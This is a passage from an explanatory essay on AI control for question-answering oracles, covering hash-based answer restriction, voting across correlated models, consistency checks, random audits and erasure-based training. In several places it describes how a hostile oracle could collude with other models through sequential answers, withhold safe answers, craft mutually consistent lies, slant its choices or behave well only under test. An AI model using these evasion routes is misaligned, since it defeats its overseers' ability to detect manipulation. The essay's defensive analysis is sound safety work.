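Suppose there are a thousand dangerous answers among a trillion acceptable ones, so that |*D*| = 10^3 and |*S*| = 10^12, and the operator sets *m* to 10^7. The chance that a dangerous answer survives is at most 10^3/10^7, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that no acceptable answer survives is below 10^7/10^12, or 1 in 100,000. Over 1,000 questions with a fresh hash function each time, the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 10%. The operator has to settle each question before drawing its hash function. Otherwise, the oracle could steer the operator towards a question for which a dangerous answer survives.

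The drawback is that the oracle's task becomes harder. If it can only produce acceptable answers and test them one by one, it needs ten million attempts on average, or nearly three hours at a thousand attempts a second. Fischer suggests that a smaller *m* might be enough against an oracle of limited ability, which may be unable to find a dangerous answer even if a few survive. This assumes that as *m* rises, dangerous answers become harder to find at least as fast as safe ones do, which Fischer has not explored in detail.

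The guarantee also depends on two numbers that nobody knows. Fischer proposes estimating |*S*| from similar problems with known solutions, and admits that it is unclear how to choose *m* in practice. The post reports no experiment. If dangerous answers are common, as Gwern thinks they are, no value of *m* will remove them all and leave a useful number of safe ones. Fischer accepts that the method suits only goals whose acceptable answers are mostly safe, and calls it a last resort.

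Rewording can also cause trouble here because *D* and *S* are sets of texts, so two wordings of the same plan count as two answers. If a dangerous plan has 24 places where either of two synonyms would do, it has about 17 million wordings, and with *m* = 10^7 an average of 1.7 of them survive. An operator who estimated |*D*| by counting dangerous plans would set *m* much too low. Requiring a standard form, with only one way to write each plan, would reduce the problem.

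Random restriction does more harm than good when the answer list is short. If the operator keeps a random quarter of a list of 32 companies, the oracle's choice shrinks from 5 bits to about 3, but the best company is missing three times out of four.

### A harmful series of harmless answers

The set *D* contains only answers that are dangerous on their own. Answers from outside *D* can still do harm in combination, and the 10% bound does not cover this. The oracle also has many answers to choose from when constructing such a combination. With *m* = 10^7, about 100,000 acceptable answers remain for each question. Choosing among them gives the oracle 16.6 bits per question, or 16,600 bits over 1,000 questions.

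A larger *m* leaves less freedom, at the cost of more questions that have no acceptable answer at all:

| *m* | Chance that a dangerous answer survives in 1,000 questions (at most) | Chance that a question has no acceptable answer (below) | Acceptable answers left per question | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 10% | 0.001% | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 10^8 | 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 13.3 |
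| 10^9 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 10^10 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 10^11 | 0.001% | 10% | 10 | 3.3 |

The last two columns are averages that leave out the option of refusing. Even at *m* = 10^11, a thousand questions would give the oracle about 3,300 bits, far more than the 20 or so that a bit budget allows when *p* is one in a billion.

Fischer's bound is closely related to the one for bit budgets. In the example, a randomly drawn acceptable answer is dangerous with probability *p* = 10^3/10^12, or one in a billion. The oracle chooses among about 10^5 survivors, and 10^5 × 10^-9 is 1 in 10,000, the same as |*D*|/*m*.

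The same counting works for a series of questions. Suppose one in a billion pairs of acceptable answers is harmful. There are 10^24 pairs, so 10^15 of them are harmful, and each survives two fresh hash functions with probability 1/*m*^2. With *m* = 10^7, 10 harmful pairs survive on average, so the operator has no guarantee. With *m* = 10^11, the average is 10^-7, so the chance that any survive is at most one in ten million. If harmful series stay equally rare as the series gets longer, each further question multiplies this bound by ten, and it reaches 100% at nine questions.

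When *m* is close to |*S*|, only about one acceptable answer remains, so the hash function largely determines the answer and the oracle can do little more than give it or withhold it. Fischer points out that this comes close to quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. At any smaller *m*, a bias can persist. If half of the acceptable answers favour field A and ten answers remain, the oracle can nearly always pick one that favours A.

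### Lowering *m* after a refusal

An operator who gets no answer from the oracle may be tempted to try again with a smaller *m*. *How to safely use an optimizer* warns that this could be very dangerous, because the oracle may be withholding safe answers until *m* is low enough for a dangerous one to be allowed. Suppose the operator starts at 10^11 and divides *m* by ten after each refusal, drawing a fresh hash function each time. The risk at each attempt is at most 10^3/*m*. When *m* reaches 10^4, the bound on the total risk is about 11%, and at 10^3 an average of one dangerous answer is allowed.

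As with extensions to a bit budget, the operator can avoid the trap by setting the lowest permitted *m* in advance and dropping the question if the attempt at that *m* fails.

An operator who drops the question still does not know why the oracle refused. In the example with *m* = 10^7, fewer than 1 in 100,000 questions have no acceptable answer left, so a refusal almost certainly means that the oracle either could not find an acceptable answer or withheld it. The operator cannot tell which from a single oracle's refusal.

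Fischer replies that an operator who has access to different oracles, or who can modify one in light of its performance, can compare the results. If another oracle answers the same question under the same hash function, then an answer existed, and the first oracle was either less capable or withholding it. The comparison fails if every oracle above a certain ability level withholds answers to the same questions. Fischer thinks this might happen if problems fall into natural classes, because each oracle could then work out which questions the others would refuse.

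## Using several independently trained models

Besides comparing refusals, an operator with several models can divide the questions among them, so that no single model controls the whole series of answers, or put every question to all of them and let people read only the majority answer. Both arrangements work best if the models fail in different ways, but most evidence suggests that current language models often fail together.

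### Dividing the questions

The series of twenty questions, each with eight options and a refusal, can be split among five models so that each answers four. People still read 63.4 bits in total, but each model controls only its own four answers, which have 9^4, or 6,561, possible combinations.

Suppose one model is hostile and the other four are honest. The comparison with dice then applies only to the four questions the hostile model answers. If some harm would have a one-in-a-billion chance with dice answering those four questions and the honest models answering the rest, the hostile model can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 150,000. Two hostile models working together control eight answers, and the bound rises to 4.3%. With three, the bound no longer limits the chance of harm.

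Assigning the questions at random also disrupts plans that depend on answering particular ones. Two given questions have a 16% chance of going to the same model, and three have a chance of under 2%.

The drawback is that each model receives only part of the problem. The operator could supply the earlier answers as context, but then a later model could build on them, which can be dangerous, as explained below.

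### Reading only the vote

If five models each answer the same question from a list of eight options, there are 8^5, or 32,768, possible combinations of answers, so someone who reads all five is exposed to 15 bits. If a program counts the votes and prints only the winning option, the reader is exposed to 3 bits, or 3.17 if the program can also report that no option won a majority. Printing the size of the majority as well would raise this to 4.6 bits.

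A vote therefore uses as much of the bit budget as one model's answer, and this ceiling holds even if all five models collude. Its advantage over a single model is that a lone hostile model decides a yes/no question only if the other four split evenly. If each honest model independently gives the right answer 90% of the time, that happens on about 5% of questions. If the honest models are in effect guessing at random, it happens on 37.5%.

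When the operator divides the questions instead, a hostile model decides 20% of them, however clear or close they are. Voting is therefore the better defence when honest models mostly agree, and dividing the questions is better when the choices are close. The foundation choosing between equally good projects is an extreme case of close choices. With 200 pairs of projects, and every model choosing independently, field A could expect the following number of grants:

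| Behaviour of the five models | Questions divided | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One names A 55% of the time, four choose evenly | 102 | 104 |
| One always names A, four choose evenly | 120 | 138 |
| All five name A 55% of the time | 110 | 119 |

In the last row, the lean is worse with voting than with a single model, which would give A about 110 grants. Voting strengthens a slight preference that all the voters share, by the same arithmetic that makes a majority of independent voters, each slightly better than chance, right more often than any one of them. An operator worried mainly about a lean common to all available models should probably not use a vote on close questions.

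### What a shared cause does to the vote

Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of being biased in a particular direction, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are biased is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Now add a 5% chance of a shared cause that biases all five at once, such as a data set that every developer used. The chance of a biased majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or 5.8%. Increasing the panel to nine models brings this down only to 5.1%, because extra models do nothing about the shared cause.

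A common summary of this problem is the effective number of models,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between two models' errors. The correlation is 0 if one model's errors carry no information about another's, and 1 if the two always err together. Five models with *r* = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 1.7.

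*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the idea to work on voting by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). The formula describes how much the vote count varies, not the chance of a biased majority. In the shared-cause example, *r* is about 0.31 and the effective number is 2.2, but the operator could not tell from these figures that about 86% of the biased majorities come from all five models failing for the same reason. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses error rates directly. It finds that when all pairs of models are equally correlated, the error can level off above zero as more models are added.

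### How independent real models are

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or base architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

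Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected between accurate models. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend is a problem for an operator because the models most worth consulting may also be the least independent.

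In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five models were equivalent to 1.96. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimated that groups of people were about twice as independent, but did so by drawing labels from the pooled human answers rather than following individual people.

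Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to the worked example with *r* = 0.6 in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*. They asked five small models which of about 65,000 software packages involved cryptography, and estimated a correlation of 0.52 between the models' votes and an effective number of 1.6 models. This correlation includes cases where the models agree because they are all right, so it overstates how often they fail together. After they tailored the instructions to each model, the vote did slightly better than the best single model on a combined measure of missed packages and false alarms.

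In other cases, the majority vote does worse than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

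These studies all count ordinary errors on questions with known answers. None tests whether models share a bias in open-ended advice, let alone whether they would collude. Still, if separately built models choose the same wrong answers in an exam, their preferences among research projects or suppliers are probably not independent either.

### An older experiment with independent programs

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often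 than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They varied the model, the software around it and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial check. On the million test cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The question an operator asks an oracle can likewise cause several models to fail together. If "best site" could mean cheapest or safest, five models may all choose the same wrong reading, and using more varied models may not help.

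Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures at all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved without any errors from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that gain, so asking one model five times is a poor substitute for asking five models.

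### Traits that pass through training data

Developers sometimes train one model on text written by another, which can pass on opinions stated in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through text that never mentions it. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes also came to prefer cats. If a consequential bias spread this way, an operator could read all of the training text and find nothing wrong.

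This hidden transfer seems to be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. It disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. In one test, a student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in about 13% when the researchers removed them. These results make hidden transfer a less likely explanation for correlated errors in general. Shared source material and similar training methods are more plausible causes.

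### Why the order of answers matters

Even models with nothing in common may have a reason to cooperate if each can gain from a harmful series of answers. Armstrong argues that whether low-bandwidth oracles cooperate depends partly on whether they see one another's answers.

In the earlier example, two oracles each supply half of an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each earns 0.8 on average for answering honestly, the maximum of 1 if together they complete a harmful message, and nothing if only half of that message is produced.

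If the oracles answer in turn, the second sees the first one's answer. If that answer contains the first half of the harmful message, the second oracle can complete it and earn a reward of 1, more than it would earn by answering honestly. The first oracle can predict this, so it supplies the first half. Each oracle chooses its answer based only on what that answer will cause. With more oracles, the same reasoning works backwards from the last to the first, as long as the reward arrives before any oracle's episode ends.

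Now suppose the two oracles answer simultaneously. An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer takes the other's answer as given. If it expects that answer to be honest, it gains nothing by giving half of a harmful message, so it answers honestly too. Armstrong therefore classes this arrangement as safe. That seems slightly too strong, because an oracle that was more than 80% sure of the other's cooperation would do better by joining in. Adding oracles makes such confidence harder to reach. If five were needed, and each thought the others would decide independently, each would have to be about 95% sure of every other oracle's cooperation.

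Simultaneous answers offer no such protection if the oracles treat their choices as linked. An oracle might reason that similar systems facing the same problem will choose as it does. It would then compare 0.8 if all the oracles are honest with 1 if they all cooperate, and choose the harmful message. It is unclear whether a trained language model would reason this way. Copies of one model would have the best grounds for doing so, which is another reason to use different models.

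Oracles can run an hour apart and still count as simultaneous if the later one has not been exposed to the earlier answers or any of their effects. The operator can ensure this by writing all the questions in advance, keeping the answers out of later questions, and releasing no answers until every model has finished. This rules out follow-up questions, as drawing questions at random does.

Voting doesn't remove this restriction. The five models may vote simultaneously on question 1, but if question 2 mentions the result, the models are answering in turn again. An operator who needs follow-up questions can instead follow Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule and settle every reward from question 1 before asking question 2.

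### Choosing the models

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In the data from Kim and colleagues, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the average agreement of 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93.

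Ruling out models that descend from the same base model is still worthwhile, and this can be checked directly when the weights are public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. Among 210 pairs of models, the tests correctly identified every pair with a common origin, and they still worked after one model had been trained much further. However, they don't detect shared training data, so two models trained on the same text from different starting points would count as independent.

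Many of the strongest models are available only as a service, so outsiders cannot inspect their weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests that can work from a model's output instead, but they require the original developer's training data, which developers may be reluctant to share. The tests also need either a lot of output or the retraining of several models. An operator would usually have to ask the developers what data they used and whether any of it came from another model on the panel, and could do little to check their answers.

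An operator can measure how often the models fail together by asking every candidate a few hundred questions with known answers, on subjects close to the real ones, and calculating *r*. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 questions. Kohli advises caution if the effective number of models is less than half the actual number. Neither Kohli's panel nor the five small models in the cryptography study would meet that standard. A good result would be reassuring about ordinary errors, but the test could miss a bias that appears only in matters of judgement, or a model that behaves well on anything resembling a test.

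Measuring how often models make the same mistakes can also reveal undisclosed connections between them. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An operator who put both on a panel of five because they came from different companies would have given two of the five votes to what was nearly a single model.

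## Checking answers against each other and against the world

Models that share errors can all agree and still be wrong, so an operator also needs ways to test the answers. The easiest test is to look for contradictions among one model's answers. Agreement between models is better evidence, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Comparing an answer with a measurement or an outcome gives far stronger evidence than either, but it is slow and expensive, and for some questions impossible.

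### Contradictions

Suppose an oracle gives a 30% chance that a harbour will flood next year and, in reply to a separate question, an 80% chance that it won't. The two figures should sum to 100%, so at least one is wrong. If the oracle then gives a 20% chance of a flood at some point in the next two years, that figure conflicts with the 30%, because the two-year period includes next year. The operator can spot both inconsistencies without knowing anything about floods, but can't tell from them which answers to correct.

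In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea into a general method for testing systems whose answers people cannot judge. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, so the two ratings should match. Across 200,000 positions, they differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1% and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many of the large discrepancies as random sampling did.

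Language models did much worse. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule about opposites on 10.9% of question pairs, and a rule linking conditional probabilities on 58.8% of question sets. When the researchers told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together, failures on opposites fell to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

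In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules and measured each violation by the profit it would guarantee to someone betting against the forecaster. For example, a forecaster that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning would pay $1.20 for two bets that return at most $1 in total. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of the pairs of opposite questions taken from prediction markets. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, although the link varied from rule to rule. Violations of a conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions, while violations of the rule about opposites had a correlation of −0.36 on another set.

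Recent models pass many of the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two such rules, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven frontier models nearly always gave probabilities that summed to about 1. Potash's harder test asks for the same probability in two ways. In one item, a newspaper of unknown reliability reports on a factory closure. The correct chance that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The factory closes with probability 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance should be

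0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked each model for all of these figures in separate conversations. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of the figures implied by their other answers. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, had inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. The check also helped find bad answers, since the average error was two to five times as large where the inconsistency was large.

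### Consistent and wrong

An operator can make answers consistent without making them much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy one rule at a time and found that this did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with the other rules. They also point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search still contradicted itself across related questions. Moving its answers to a nearby consistent set removed every consistency violation they measured but reduced the error score by only 2.8%. Prompting a language model with no additional training to reconcile the answers also removed every violation but made the error score 4% worse. Their own method, which trains a model to compare the reasoning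 behind related forecasts, cut violations by 82 to 90% and the error score by 9.3%. Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which rewarding a model for forecasts that came true reduced its contradictions, although the training did not target them.

A dishonest oracle could easily pass a consistency check by making its false answers agree. To exaggerate a 30% flood risk, it could raise the probability of a flood to 50%, lower the probability of no flood from 70% to 50%, and adjust every related answer to match. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) considers a similar objection, that a search for consistent answers might settle on a conspiracy theory, and argues that most such falsehoods conflict with what a model learned in training. This may be a good answer for honest mistakes, but a capable oracle could choose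 falsehoods that fit together. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency is easier to maintain when telling the truth. This is plausible for a long cross-examination, but reading one would exhaust a small bit budget.

Agreement between models has the same weakness. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) found that models largely agreed when sorting statements into true and false, but the researchers did not know how many of the statements were mislabeled.

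Contradictions are also harder to interpret when answers are self-fulfilling. If announcing that a bank will fail would cause a run on it, either "it will fail" or "it will survive" could come true once announced. Two accurate answers can therefore contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not allow for this.

### Settling each part before asking the next

Armstrong and O'Rourke require one oracle's score to be final before the next oracle starts. This rule suits questions that divide into parts that can each be tested. Suppose one of a pipeline's 1,024 sections is leaking. The operator asks one oracle which of 32 stretches contains the leak. Engineers close the valves at both ends of the stretch it names and watch the pressure, and the oracle gets its score and shuts down. The operator then asks another oracle which of the 32 sections in that stretch is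 leaking, and the engineers test the section it names.

This removes the opening for a joint message because the two rewards are never undecided at the same time:

1. When the first oracle answers, only the pressure test can earn it a reward. It receives its final score before the second half of any message exists, so it gains nothing by supplying the first half.

2. When the second oracle answers, its own reward is still undecided, and it might like to complete a harmful message. But the position of the leak has determined the first half, so it has no partner.

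3. The operator already knows the first half and can check all 32 possible continuations before asking the second question, instead of checking 1,024 pairs.

The score has to stay final. If the operator gives a bonus at the end of the year to whichever oracle proved most useful, the first oracle's reward again depends on later events. The test also has to leave the first oracle little choice of answer. If ten stretches are leaking, it can pass by naming any of them, which gives it 3.3 bits to use as it likes. Like other defences built on episodic reward, this one assumes that each oracle pursues only its own score.

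Many important questions can't be divided like this because their parts can't be judged separately. Asking whether a hospital should go in the north or the south is a sensible first step towards finding the best site, but nobody can check the answer until they know the best site. Legal strategies and bridge designs have the same problem. Other questions can be divided, but checking the parts takes too long, as in a research programme whose five stages each need a year to show results.

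### Scoring advice against a random choice

Some advice has no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. A funder can still assess the oracle's choice of project by also backing a randomly drawn one and comparing the two. In the earlier example from *Contest*, the oracle gets a fixed reward if its choice does better. Armstrong and O'Rourke would instead vary the reward with the size of the difference, and they note that the funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

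If we ignore luck, a project better than 90% of the list beats a random one 90% of the time, so under the fixed reward the oracle's expected reward is the percentile rank of its choice. It maximizes that reward by naming the best project, even though the funder never learns which one that was.

The funder can learn very little about the oracle from one comparison, since a random recommendation wins half the time. Winning five comparisons out of five would be more convincing, because a random adviser does that only 3% of the time, while an adviser that always picks projects at the 90th percentile does it 59% of the time.

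The reward also does little to stop the oracle from favouring some good options over others. With a million projects, an oracle that names the hundredth best instead of the best, because it belongs to field A, loses about one ten-thousandth of its expected reward. The people judging the results should not know which project the oracle recommended, because that knowledge could affect their verdict. The recommendation could also attract better staff or extra money to the project.

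### Random audits

An operator who can't afford to verify every answer can verify a random sample. If each answer has a 10% chance of a full check, and 20 answers in the series are manipulated, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If an operator checks each answer with a probability of 10%, the chance of checking at least one manipulated answer is 10% when there is one, 41% when there are five and 99% when there are 44, regardless of the total number of answers. The operator has to choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them, because otherwise the oracle could be honest only when it expects a check.

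Catching manipulation is easier than deterring it. In the earlier illustration, an oracle earned an average reward of 0.8 for honesty and 1 for completing a harmful message. If a 10% audit cancels the reward of any oracle it catches, manipulation still has an expected reward of 0.9. The audit rate would have to exceed 20% before honesty earned a higher expected reward, and the audit result would have to arrive before the episode ended.

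All of this assumes that an auditor who looks at a manipulated answer will recognise it. If the auditor might not, the 88% figure falls quickly:

| Chance that a check recognises manipulation | Chance of catching at least one of 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% |

An auditor who checks only whether answers are correct may be near the bottom of this table. The insecure database in Gwern's example would work, so the answer would pass that auditor's check.

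Omissions are also hard to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language models could find a single planted error in notes of medical consultations. They paired each flawed note with a clean version and measured how often the model gave the flawed one a lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Changing the wording or taking a vote didn't make the models usable for catching omissions.

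Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped. One version of this method found 24.6% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. If those rates carried over to an audit of 200 answers from a series of 2,000 containing 20 harmful omissions, the audit would have a 39% chance of catching at least one. It would also raise about five false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be a real omission. People may do better, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

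A summary can be slanted even when every fact is present and correct, so checking the facts alone would miss the slant. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote a neutral summary, then another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. Across 160 scenarios, the goal made almost no difference to which facts the models included, but the favourable facts tended to appear earlier and the wording became kinder to the institution.

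*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that, in fact-checking programs, a claim can follow logically from true premises and still mislead. A fixed list of answers stops the oracle from choosing its wording, but it still chooses which answer to give.

### Testing the series for a lean

A bias that no single answer reveals may still be visible across many answers. To look for one, the operator can record the oracle's answers to questions where staff had already judged the options equally good. The operator also needs to decide in advance which bias to test for, such as favoring field A over field B. An unbiased oracle should choose each side about half the time.

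The number of answers needed to detect a lean depends on its size. With *n* free choices, chance moves field A's share by about 0.5/√*n*. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has its threshold at 1.96 times that distance from one half. For an 80% chance of detection, a lean of size *d* must be a further 0.84 times that distance beyond the threshold. So *d* = 2.8 × 0.5/√*n*, and *n* is about 2/*d*^2.

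| Share of choices going to field A | Answers needed | Extra choices for A by then |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 98 |
| 55% | 780 | 39 |
| 60% | 190 | 19 |
| 70% | 47 | 9 |

A small lean therefore diverts more decisions than a large one before the test is likely to detect it. The operator also has to guess the right direction to test for. Testing 20 directions at once would give at least one false alarm about 64% of the time if the tests were independent. Correcting for this raises the number of answers needed to detect a 55% lean from 780 to about 1,500.

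The same test works on errors, but an audit usually finds too few of them. If 5% of 2,000 answers are wrong and the operator audits a tenth of the answers, the audit finds about 10 errors. At least nine would have to favour the same side before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Options that seem equal to staff may not be equal. The paired design in *JANUS* suggests a partial solution, which is to change only the suspect feature. An operator worried about favouritism between suppliers could submit the same bid under each supplier's name and see whether the recommendation changes. A program could run hundreds of these pairs before the oracle's advice affects any real contract and report only whether the oracle passed, which uses 1 bit of the budget. But an oracle that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

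If the test finds a lean, the operator can flip a coin between options that staff consider equal instead of asking the oracle to choose. It would probably be better to do this from the start.

A clean result doesn't rule out a plan made up of specific choices, some for A and some for B. The test also doesn't catch errors that point in different directions. Most of the persistent inconsistency in Potash's data was of that kind, and a check on the average would have missed it.

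### When answers disagree

The safest response to a contradiction is usually to treat the question as unanswered. The operator can then take a measurement, leave the decision to staff, or use a default chosen in advance. Splitting the difference is usually less safe, because there is no general rule about which answer to trust. When the two routes in Potash's test clearly disagreed, the indirect figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

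Asking again until the answers agree uses up the bit budget. A probability rounded to the nearest ten points has 11 possible values, or 12 outcomes with a refusal, so each answer carries 3.6 bits. An operator who reads the probability of an event and of its opposite uses 7.2 bits. Three rounds use 21.5 bits, which exceeds a 20-bit budget for the whole series. The oracle also influences when the questioning stops and which pair of answers the operator accepts, because it can give inconsistent answers in the earlier rounds.

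A program can compare the answers instead and print either the agreed figure or a notice that there isn't one. The reader then sees one of 12 outcomes, or 3.6 bits, however many times the program asks. But each extra attempt makes agreement weaker evidence, because two randomly chosen figures sum to 100% about 9% of the time, and over ten attempts at least one pair will do so 61% of the time. The operator should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and keep it small. To smooth out random variation, the program can average a fixed number of answers, although this won't remove inconsistencies that remain when the questions are reworded.

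Disagreements are also a reasonable guide to which answers to verify in full, but they can't replace the random audit, because an error that all the models share, or a lie that is consistent with the oracle's other answers, produces no disagreement.

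## Erasure: training an oracle only on answers nobody reads

Erasure is meant to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate, while audits and consistency checks are meant to catch manipulation that it already has a reason to attempt. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed erasure as the basis of their counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

### One question, step by step

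1. The operator asks about a quantity *F* that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and names in advance the source that the system will use.

2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*, which goes into storage where nobody can see it.

3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event occurs. Its probability is the erasure rate, ε.

4. If the event occurs, nobody reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with *o* and gives the oracle its score, which ends the episode.

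5. If the event does not occur, the operator shuts the oracle down at once with a reward of zero. Only then does anyone read the answer.

The draw comes after the answer so that the oracle cannot treat answers that will be erased differently from answers that will be read. An oracle that could predict which answers would be erased could be accurate in those and write anything in the others without losing any reward. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, describes a closely related scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He also places the draw after the answer and requires that the learner be unable to predict it. He doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, though an operator who fears a very capable oracle might want one anyway.

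The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. If scores are always negative, as when they are penalties for error, the oracle does better when its answer isn't erased, and if they are always positive, it does better when its answer is erased.

### Why an honest forecast earns the most

The reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if the erasure event E occurs and 0 if it does not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true expectation earns the best expected score. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)^2, the squared error with a minus sign. With that choice, the best answer follows in four steps:

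1. Only erasures pay, so the expected reward is ε times the expected score given erasure. The factor ε is the same for every answer and does not affect which one is best.

2. The expected score given erasure is −Var(*F* | E) − (𝔼(*F* | E) − *o*)^2. The first term is the variance of the outcome, and the second is the squared gap between the answer and the expected outcome.

3. When E occurs nobody reads *o*, so the choice of *o* changes neither the variance nor the expected outcome.

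4. Only the gap is left for the oracle to control, and it is zero when *o* = 𝔼(*F* | E). The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Step 3 would fail for an ordinary oracle, which can improve its score by changing *F* as well as by predicting it.

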